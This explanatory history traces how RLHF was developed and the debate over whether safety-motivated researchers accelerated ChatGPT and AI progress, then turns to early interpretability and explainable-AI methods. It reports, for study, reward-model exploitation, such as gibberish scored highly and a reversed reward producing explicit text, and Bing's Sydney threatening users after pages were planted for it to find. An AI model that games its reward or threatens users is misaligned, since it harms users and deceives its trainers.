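Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives an answer once in 1,000 tries and the model in training gives it once in 10. The ratio is 100, and its natural logarithm is 4.6. With β = 0.1, which Ziegler's team used for news summaries, the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward for that answer. The average of the logarithm over the answers of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

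The ideal model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

So training reweights the original model's possible answers. Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the better answer's share rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.1, it rises to over 99.9%.

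Suppose the reward model also wrongly gives a score of 3 to a string of gibberish that the original model would write once in 10²⁰ tries. With β = 0.1, the ideal model still almost never writes it, because its weight is only about 10⁻⁷. With β = 0.04, the ideal model writes it more than 99% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore let the reward model's rare mistakes dominate the output. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty, the model trained for cheerfulness produced phrases such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

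A coding error reversed the reward, but the other part of the objective still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit.

Ziegler's team credits the penalty to two papers by Jaques and colleagues from outside safety research. The first, from 2017, used rewards based on music theory and had "KL-control" in its title, and the second, from 2019, was about dialogue. Learning a reward from comparisons also had a commercial precedent, since researchers had used similar methods to rank search results from users' clicks. Safety researchers combined these parts and applied them to large language models.

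### Better summaries, then instructions

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team fixed what had gone wrong the year before. They collected judgements in large batches, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and checked that labellers agreed with the researchers. Labellers did so 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The team also used larger models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

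People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to the human ones about 65% of the time.

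The comparison with imitation was not quite fair. Training the largest model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labellers worked for thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not spend the same effort on collecting high-quality human-written summaries and training a model on those. The experiment therefore shows that feedback beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that it made better use of people's time. They describe their motive as partly a longer-term concern that more powerful systems will make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

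OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to any request a customer might make. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to train the InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, and smaller versions of it.

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.
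2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons.
3. The model trained against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with the usual penalty for drifting.

The training made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding a third term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well.

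| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | Share of comparisons won by InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on contractors' answers only (step 1) | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on the FLAN data | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on the T0 data | 79% |

People preferred the answers of even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the full GPT-3. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, but a separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. At full size, steps 1 and 3 took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

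### Instruction tuning as a substitute

The last two rows of the table show the nearest alternative to human feedback. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from a research collaboration organised by Hugging Face, both appeared in 2021. Both teams took public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, added a written instruction to each example, and trained a model to give the known answer. This method needed no rankings or reward model. Ouyang and colleagues report that studies of this kind consistently found improvement on tasks the model had not trained on. So other researchers were already teaching language models to follow instructions.

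The OpenAI team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection of public datasets. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and worse than GPT-3 trained on the contractors' answers. The team attributed this to public datasets containing mostly tasks that a program can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test favoured InstructGPT because OpenAI used its own customers' prompts and its own versions of the rival models, but the public datasets did differ from what customers asked for.

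A company that noticed this mismatch could have paid people to write answers to more realistic requests. This is step 1 of InstructGPT's training, and it doesn't need a reward model. Ouyang's team notes in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before releasing them. Christiano says that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

The 73% in the table suggests that people could tell the difference. But it overstates the advantage of rankings, because InstructGPT was trained on the contractors' rankings in addition to the written answers. A fair test would have spent the hours used for ranking on more written answers for the comparison model. Without RLHF, language models would still have learned to follow instructions by about 2022, though their answers would probably have been somewhat worse.

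### What the language researchers lacked

| Work | Task | Source of feedback | Amount of human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov and colleagues, 2016 | Translation | Program | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Translation | Program imitating people | None |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Translation | University students | 800 rated translations |
| *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, 2019 | News summaries | People | 2,500 rated summaries |
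| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Style and summaries | Contractors | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reddit summaries | Contractors | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Any request | About 40 contractors | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |

The translation researchers of 2017 and 2018 did not have large pretrained models. Christiano's failed prototype is good evidence that this mattered, because he had the motive, the method and a strong colleague, but could not make human feedback work on a recurrent network. Two years later, a team with the same aims succeeded with GPT-2. Safety motivation contributed little to the development of pretrained models, although the same people sometimes worked on both the models and human feedback. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and two of the feedback papers.

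The language researchers also collected far less feedback, partly because they had less money and partly because they expected to get it from the users of commercial systems. Nguyen's group pointed out that companies offering translation could get ratings from their users "for free". Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explain why such ratings are hard to use. A commercial system shows users only its best guess, so they can't rate other answers that might have been better, and the ratings they do give can be careless or malicious. They wrote that how best to learn from real-world human feedback had been "scarcely researched".

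Paying contractors solves most of these problems, because researchers can train them, show them several answers to the same request and drop those who do poor work. Scale AI was already selling this service, so any large technology company could have bought it. OpenAI's safety staff were willing to spend the money years before a product justified it.

The Heidelberg group, which included Riezler and Kreutzer, worked on learning from ratings for about five years despite modest results. But millions of professional translations were available, and training on them worked much better than training on ratings. Christiano's team at OpenAI chose tasks without a single right answer, which suited their longer-term aim of supervising stronger systems. When their 2019 summarization models turned out to mostly copy text from the source, a team that only wanted good summaries might well have returned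 to imitating human-written ones. Their longer-term aim gave Christiano's team a reason to try again, and their second attempt produced the clearest evidence that the method worked.

Without safety-motivated researchers, others would still have trained reward models for summaries at the same time, since Böhm's group did so in the same month. The large-scale version would have come later. By 2021, companies and universities were working on instruction tuning, and a company that had paid for written answers in 2022 could have moved on to rankings in 2023. This suggests that safety-motivated work brought the method behind InstructGPT forward by one to two years. The critic who argued with Christiano about RLHF wrote that, by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF training. OpenAI had published the summary results two years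 earlier, so if the critic is right, other laboratories were slow to copy the method, and the gain may have been closer to two years, or longer.

This gain should not be added to the one or two years that safety motivation probably saved on the 2017 paper, because the language work had to wait for better models anyway. If someone had published the 2017 method in late 2018, a team could have picked it up when GPT-2 arrived and lost only the time that Irving's team spent preparing.

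Safety researchers also affected the direction of the work. Ouyang's team judged InstructGPT by whether it was helpful, honest and harmless, criteria from a 2021 paper whose first author, Amanda Askell, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Companies still use these words to describe what their chatbots should be. If translation researchers had developed the method, it might have aimed only at user satisfaction and used star ratings instead of comparisons. Once Kreutzer's group adjusted for each rater's habits, raters agreed more on five-point scores than on comparisons. Ziegler's team tried scores from 1 to 10 but dropped them because labellers' standards drifted.

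### Preference learning in current training

After 2022 the method spread well beyond the people who developed it. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues note in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) that people had credited it for the success of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They accept that it improved language models but call it "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical, partly because companies leave contractors to decide what "harmless" means. They also describe a variant in which a language model ranks the answers, at about a tenth of the cost of human ranking by one estimate.

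By 2025, developers were relying heavily on another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, popularized this approach with its R1 model in January 2025. R1's training still used reward models for general requests that no program could check. Preference learning has therefore become one of several stages of training, and its share of training has probably shrunk as checkable tasks have grown more important. It is likely to remain in use in 2026 for tasks such as drafting a letter of condolence, where the quality of an answer depends on people's judgment.

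## Did safety researchers bring ChatGPT forward?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could chat with a language model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than they could recall for any other consumer app. If safety-motivated researchers brought RLHF forward by a year or two, they may have brought ChatGPT forward as well. That depends on whether a company could have built a successful chatbot without RLHF.

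Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued about this in early 2023 in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off a dangerous race. Christiano argued that his own research had contributed less to ChatGPT than people supposed.

### The argument of 2023

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he thought was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also thought nobody else had been about to supply RLHF, since only Anthropic had followed OpenAI in the year and a half he counted between the two releases. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which strengthens his argument because competitors had longer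 to act.

Christiano pointed to other differences. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was much better than GPT-3. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He wrote that the public would have caught up with the technology anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT.

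They also disagreed about what RLHF's defenders had argued earlier. Habryka said he had spent two years warning people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and that its defenders had not called it inevitable then. As far as he could remember, Christiano had doubted that the commercial effect would be large, because if it were, commercially minded researchers would have been working on it. Christiano denied having changed his mind and said his team had done the work before it mattered commercially.

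Anyone who claims credit for safety research happening two years earlier must also accept responsibility for commercial use starting that much sooner. The argument that Habryka attributed to Christiano also looks weak in hindsight. Companies had overlooked the appeal of a free chat website, so their lack of interest in RLHF was poor evidence that it had little commercial value.

### Two models and a fair comparison

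The best way to see RLHF's effect seemed to be to compare two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003, the later model, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly better.

However, text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgement. OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate the ones they rated highest. If a model gives a good answer one time in five, the chance of getting at least one good answer in five attempts at the same question is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The raters' favourites are therefore much better training examples than the model's average answer, and this method needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. The company can then repeat the process with the improved model.

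Participants in the thread disagreed about whether this was RLHF. One counted it as a kind of reinforcement learning because people's ratings decide what the model learns. Another objected that it trains the model to copy good answers, not to aim for high scores. If it counts as RLHF, both models used RLHF, and comparing them does not show what a chatbot would be like without it. If it does not, the comparison shows that a simpler way of using ratings worked nearly as well. Even then it is a poor experiment, because OpenAI may have used different training data for the two models or improved the second in other ways.

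Users' impressions also differed. One participant had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and noticed an immediate improvement when ChatGPT came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT, so there was almost no time to see whether developers would have made the RLHF model popular without the free website. Earlier instruction-following models had been on sale for months without attracting the public, but they lacked both the final stage of RLHF and the website.

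The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence, and they support Habryka's view. In the formula that Christiano's group used for comparing clips, a win rate p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 gives a difference of 1.73, and its 73% win rate against GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning gives 0.99. By this measure, RLHF accounted for 0.99 / 1.73 = 57% of the total improvement. That share is too large to say that supervised fine-tuning alone worked "nearly as well", although InstructGPT also benefited from extra labelling.

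The argument resumed in 2026 with *What just happened?*, by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher who sides with Habryka. It cites a more dramatic result, that human raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the full-size GPT-3, but mistakenly states that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang's team was describing GPT-3 without that training, so the result shows the combined value of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

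### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some early users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the best available substitute for RLHF. Habryka relied on this guess, called the result "economically unviable" and took it as a sign that RLHF had mattered a great deal.

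Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Habryka thought bad data was a plausible explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, the remaining failures would be much worse than ChatGPT's.

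Sydney could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, and some users planted pages for it to find. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4, a different model from ChatGPT's. Because the two chatbots differed in so many ways, Sydney's bad behavior reveals little about the effect of any one difference. *What just happened?* states as fact that Sydney lacked RLHF, but the evidence for this in 2023 was a guess.

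Sydney nevertheless points to the best version of Habryka's argument. A participant suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly while preventing many more bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the bad answers, so RLHF could determine whether it releases one even if the average improvement is modest. Microsoft's response is evidence against this, because it kept the chatbot online and at first limited conversations to five questions. That crude limit fits Christiano's claim that companies could fix most of the problems RLHF addresses in "hackier ways".

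### Who else was building a chatbot

Christiano's main example of someone who would have used RLHF anyway was John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought he would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

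The 2026 account supports both of them. Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and worked mainly on reinforcement learning. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model search the web for answers. *What just happened?*, written by someone who joined OpenAI that year, recalls Schulman giving a safety reason for it, roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because the question-and-answer format and RLHF were already in place.

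Schulman would probably have worked on chatbots whether or not he was concerned about catastrophe. But he had the safety researchers' tools and labelling experience, and worked with their colleagues. His case is good evidence that OpenAI would have continued without Christiano after 2020, but weak evidence about what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF for safety reasons.

Other laboratories were also training chatbots before ChatGPT's release.

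| Chatbot | Developer | RLHF before ChatGPT's release? | Link to OpenAI's safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | DeepMind | Yes | Geoffrey Irving led it after leaving OpenAI |
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Former OpenAI staff founded the company |
| LaMDA | Google | No | None evident |
| Character.AI | Start-up by two of LaMDA's developers | Unclear | None evident |

DeepMind published its work on Sparrow in September 2022, so Habryka was wrong that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with RLHF training. But he was right that no independent laboratory had it, since Irving had brought the approach to DeepMind from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said he had expected Sparrow to fail because using reinforcement learning seemed too easy, and later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was comparing Sparrow with a raw language model, so this does not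 show whether supervised fine-tuning would have been enough.

Google had LaMDA but did not open it to the general public before ChatGPT, while Character.AI opened its website in September 2022. These two cases are the best evidence that chatbots did not depend on safety researchers, and they suggest that the main obstacle was companies' reluctance to release one. Anthropic did not release Claude before ChatGPT, and *What just happened?* gives it credit for that. So the safety motive also delayed a chatbot that could have reached the public first.

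Without RLHF, OpenAI or a competitor would probably still have released a popular general chatbot, trained on written answers and the answers raters liked best, within a year of November 2022. GPT-4's underlying model was already good enough by that November. I think a delay of about six months is most likely on this evidence, though there may have been no delay.

### Days, weeks and billions

Christiano and Habryka also estimated how much sooner very powerful AI would arrive because of all this, which is a separate question from how much sooner ChatGPT arrived. In a footnote added long after he published the post, partly in response to Habryka, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over those four years, 0.3% would be about four days and 0.5% about a week. He put himself among the hundred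 people who had accelerated AI the most in that period, but not among the top ten.

Habryka's $10 billion was 2% to 5% of total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 to $500 billion, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. After Habryka explained this, Christiano said that he was probably happy to agree. If progress were proportional to money, 2% to 5% more for a year would save one to two and a half weeks. Christiano allowed for diminishing returns and guessed that a single year's increase would save less than a week and a lasting increase one to two weeks.

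Another participant thought the total was far too high. If four companies each spent $50 billion, with $300,000 salaries and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the major companies together spent $50 billion. On that total, $10 billion would be 20%, which is a lot to attribute to one product.

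Habryka had supported his figure by estimating how much investment varies from year to year. He put the variation at about half the total, or $100 to $250 billion, and attributed half of that to products. ChatGPT would then have to account for 8% to 20% of the products' share. Christiano pointed out that this test was too strict, because independent influences do not add up in a straight line. If each of 100 influences moves investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined movement is

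√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion, because many of them cancel out. In terms of variance, which does add up, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variation that Habryka attributed to products. His figure was therefore easier to defend than he had thought. After he saw the UBS estimate of ChatGPT's users, he raised it by half.

| Cause | Who estimated | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
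|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka's last estimate is higher mainly because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards general AI, and so count three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then added more time for the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race.

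Both estimates are for ChatGPT, not RLHF. If ChatGPT raised investment by 2% to 5%, and RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by six months, the extra money is worth about 0.5 to 1.3 weeks (26 weeks × 2% to 5%). Habryka's multiplier raises this to 1.6 to 6.5 weeks. These figures leave out any lasting change in how companies compete, the effect that worried Habryka most and is hardest to quantify.

The head start also did less for safety research than Christiano had hoped. He conceded in the thread that most of the follow-up work, such as debate, had not worked well with GPT-3. That work needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before it became interesting, so researchers could have waited and lost little. The 2026 author is harsher, and writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came".

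### Larger models for the sake of feedback

Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had sped up AI was that some of them had helped to train the language models themselves. *What just happened?* develops this argument. GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, but Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and he led the effort to use 10,000 graphics processors for GPT-3. He justified this partly by saying that alignment research needed more capable models. *What just happened?* quotes Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei says in 2019 that he wants a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values". In Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that the team struggled to make models follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger.

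Irving then joined DeepMind, whose leaders had paid little attention to GPT-2. He knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger, and according to Mallaby he told his new colleagues to "up their game". In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. The safety motive may therefore have affected when two of the leading laboratories developed their language models, through one small group of people.

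The motives were mixed, however. The 2026 author understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, and that Christiano opposed the scaling strategy internally. The author also argues that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. If so, someone without the safety motive could have replaced these researchers, but few people in 2019 were that far-sighted. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT models use, and had the money and computers to scale it up, but it might have taken another year or so to decide to do it.

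This effect is larger than RLHF's, because a chatbot with a weak underlying model would have failed however it was trained. It is also less certain, because the evidence is mostly recollections. The 2026 author also has a stake in the story, having worked at both companies and come to regret going along with their strategy.

### A world where nobody worried

In 2025, a LessWrong user imagined a "quiet" timeline in which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never influences anyone important, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. In this scenario, Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies develop language models as a dull business service.

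The first large models appear inside cloud services in 2021, and their developers do not collect human preferences because it is expensive. Customers deal with rude or false answers themselves. No model is trained with as much computing as GPT-3.5 until 2025, three years later than in reality. By 2026 researchers are applying learning from human preferences to finished office systems, where it reduces complaints but makes the operators complacent. Companies sell it as "variance control". Cheaper hardware then lets companies catch up quickly, and powerful AI arrives by 2028, on nearly the same schedule but with far less attention to its dangers.

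The user wrote the story to challenge people who think AI progress would be much slower without the safety movement, and acknowledged that fiction is not evidence. The user linked to it again in a later discussion on *evalu's shortform*, where one participant agreed that early warnings about AI had enabled much of the good work that followed.

One reader thought that a world without Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom would look much more like the real one, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. Thinking machines were already common in philosophy classes and science fiction, and people such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake humans. The reader thought Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped up work that many others were pursuing. The author replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, citing solar power, which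 was available but neglected for decades. The author also doubted that Microsoft or Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field.

The evidence about RLHF and scaling fits the reader's guess better than the story's three-year delay. The story removes three companies at once, including all the research they did for scientific or commercial reasons, so its delay is much longer than removing safety motivation alone would cause. But its point about direction is a good one. Engineers without a theory of dangerous AI might have treated a model's bad behaviour as a series of faults to patch, and never thought of preference learning as a way to give a system human values.

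Another reader suggested that Replika, a company that makes chatbot companions, might have discovered large language models by itself. The author answered that Replika's early recurrent networks did not scale well, and that the company soon replaced them with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2.

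## Explainable AI and the analysis of language models, 2013 to 2020

Much of the work on interpretability had motives other than AI safety, whereas most of the researchers who brought human feedback to large language models feared a catastrophe from advanced AI. From 2013, computer vision researchers developed ways to show which parts of a picture determined a network's answer, and from about 2016, language researchers tested how much grammar a network had learned. They wanted better models, scientific understanding, or explanations for users. Their work is the best available evidence of how far interpretability would have grown without safety motivation.

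### Which pixels matter

An image-recognition network processes pictures in layers, each containing many feature maps. Each map records where in the picture one kind of pattern occurs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) set out to see what those patterns were. They took the nine images that activated a feature map most strongly and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to turn each activation back into a pattern of pixels. They found corners and patches of colour in the second layer, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. One fifth-layer map responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

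The two researchers, at New York University, wanted to understand these networks so that people could improve them without relying on trial and error. They examined the network that had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 and saw that its first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, moved them across the image in smaller steps, and got a more accurate classifier.

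A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced a simpler tool, the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's score for a given label. In a linear model, the size of each pixel's weight already gives this information. A deep network has no such list of weights, but its gradient can stand in for one close to a particular image I₀, as in the attacks on malware detectors. If S is the score, then:

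S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A colour pixel has three slopes in w, for red, green and blue. Suppose adding one unit of red raises the "dog" score by 0.02, one unit of green lowers it by 0.05 and one unit of blue raises it by 0.01. The pixel's saliency is the largest of these changes, ignoring sign, which is 0.05. The program computes the whole map in one pass.

Szegedy's group posted their adversarial examples in the same month. The Oxford researchers instead used the gradient to locate objects. In a 2013 contest, their five guesses missed the correct location 46.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from labels such as "dog", not from marked positions. The European Research Council funded their work, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated a processor.

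A slope can also be 0 for a feature that is responsible for the whole score. Suppose the score equals the feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the feature's value is 2, the slope is 0. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, averages the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the average by the change in the input. Here the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the method gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full score.

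### Explaining any model

Saliency maps require access to the inside of the network, but LIME, published in 2016 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, needs only the model's output. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from an email, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If deleting "winner" lowers a spam filter's score by 40 points on average and deleting "meeting" raises it by 10, a user can see why the filter blocked the message.

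SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule that can also divide credit among founders or laboratories. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 30% chance of approval. One applicant's income alone would raise the chance to 50%, their repayment record alone would raise it to 40%, and the two together raise it to 80%. Income adds 20 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 30 points. The repayment record adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the full 50-point increase. With dozens of features there are too many orders to try, so SHAP approximates the answer.

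### Scrambling the weights

By 2018 researchers had many ways to explain a prediction but no agreed way to check whether an explanation was right. People often trusted a saliency map because it highlighted the part of the picture they would have looked at themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down in 17 steps. After each step they compared the new map with the original. Once the weights are random, the network retains nothing it learned about birds, so a map that explains why the network classified a picture as a bird should change a great deal.

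| Type of map | Calculation | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last layer of feature maps | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Slopes multiplied by pixel values | Looked similar, but positive and negative values changed places |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each layer | No change |
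| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | No change |

Guided backpropagation builds on Zeiler and Fergus's reversed network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines shapes without any training. A person who sees a bird outlined may mistake the outline for the reason behind the network's classification.

The maps in the third row looked similar because each pixel's value is multiplied by its slope. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels have the value 0, so the background stays blank and the shape of the digit appears whatever the weights are.

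In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Someone who relied on such a map to check a medical scanner's software could miss a model that had learned nothing about disease.

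Other researchers disputed part of the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and the label depended on only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. The paper also notes that nobody knows what a correct saliency map looks like. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified, including a version of SHAP, responded to random weights. The test is still a routine check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of network.

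Adebayo and colleagues list regulation, debugging and hidden bias as reasons to want explanations, and safety concern is not evident in their paper. Gilmer and Goodfellow, both co-authors, had also co-written the critique of adversarial-example research three months earlier. The only evident link to the safety community is Goodfellow's year at OpenAI.

### Regulators and generals

Adebayo and colleagues support the regulatory reason by citing a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman on a "right to explanation" in European Union law. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation that year and began to apply it in May 2018. Lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people such a right, because it mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in its non-binding preamble. Even a disputed right gave banks and insurers that automated their decisions a reason to want methods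 like LIME and SHAP.

The US military wanted explanations as well. DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an intelligence analyst who receives alerts from a system that sifts through large amounts of video and text and often raises false alarms. An alert without an explanation does little to help the analyst decide whether to pursue it. The paper also describes an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know when it is likely to fail. Gunning's programme slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), listed questions that users should be able to answer, such as "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

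Eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the tests, in which people did a task using an explainable system with full, partial or no explanations, and using an ordinary system that could not explain itself. DARPA measured an explanation by how useful it was to a person, which is a stricter standard than whether a map looks sensible.

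Some of the researchers had connections to the work on preferences and robustness. Oregon State's team included Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, who had trained agents from comparisons of short snippets of behaviour in 2012. Carnegie Mellon's included Zico Kolter, who later received Open Philanthropy funding for robustness research. Berkeley's included Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who had worked with Stuart Russell on the 2016 game in which a robot has to find out what a human wants. The researchers' motives were therefore not all independent of safety, but the programme's aims and funding were, and the money would have been available to other teams if these people had not applied.

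### Probing for grammar

Older language software relied on linguistic concepts, such as nouns, subjects and plurals, which engineers built in by hand. Neural networks worked better without them. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, explain that much of the new research tested whether the networks had learned these concepts on their own. They also trace the practice to studies from before the revival of deep learning.

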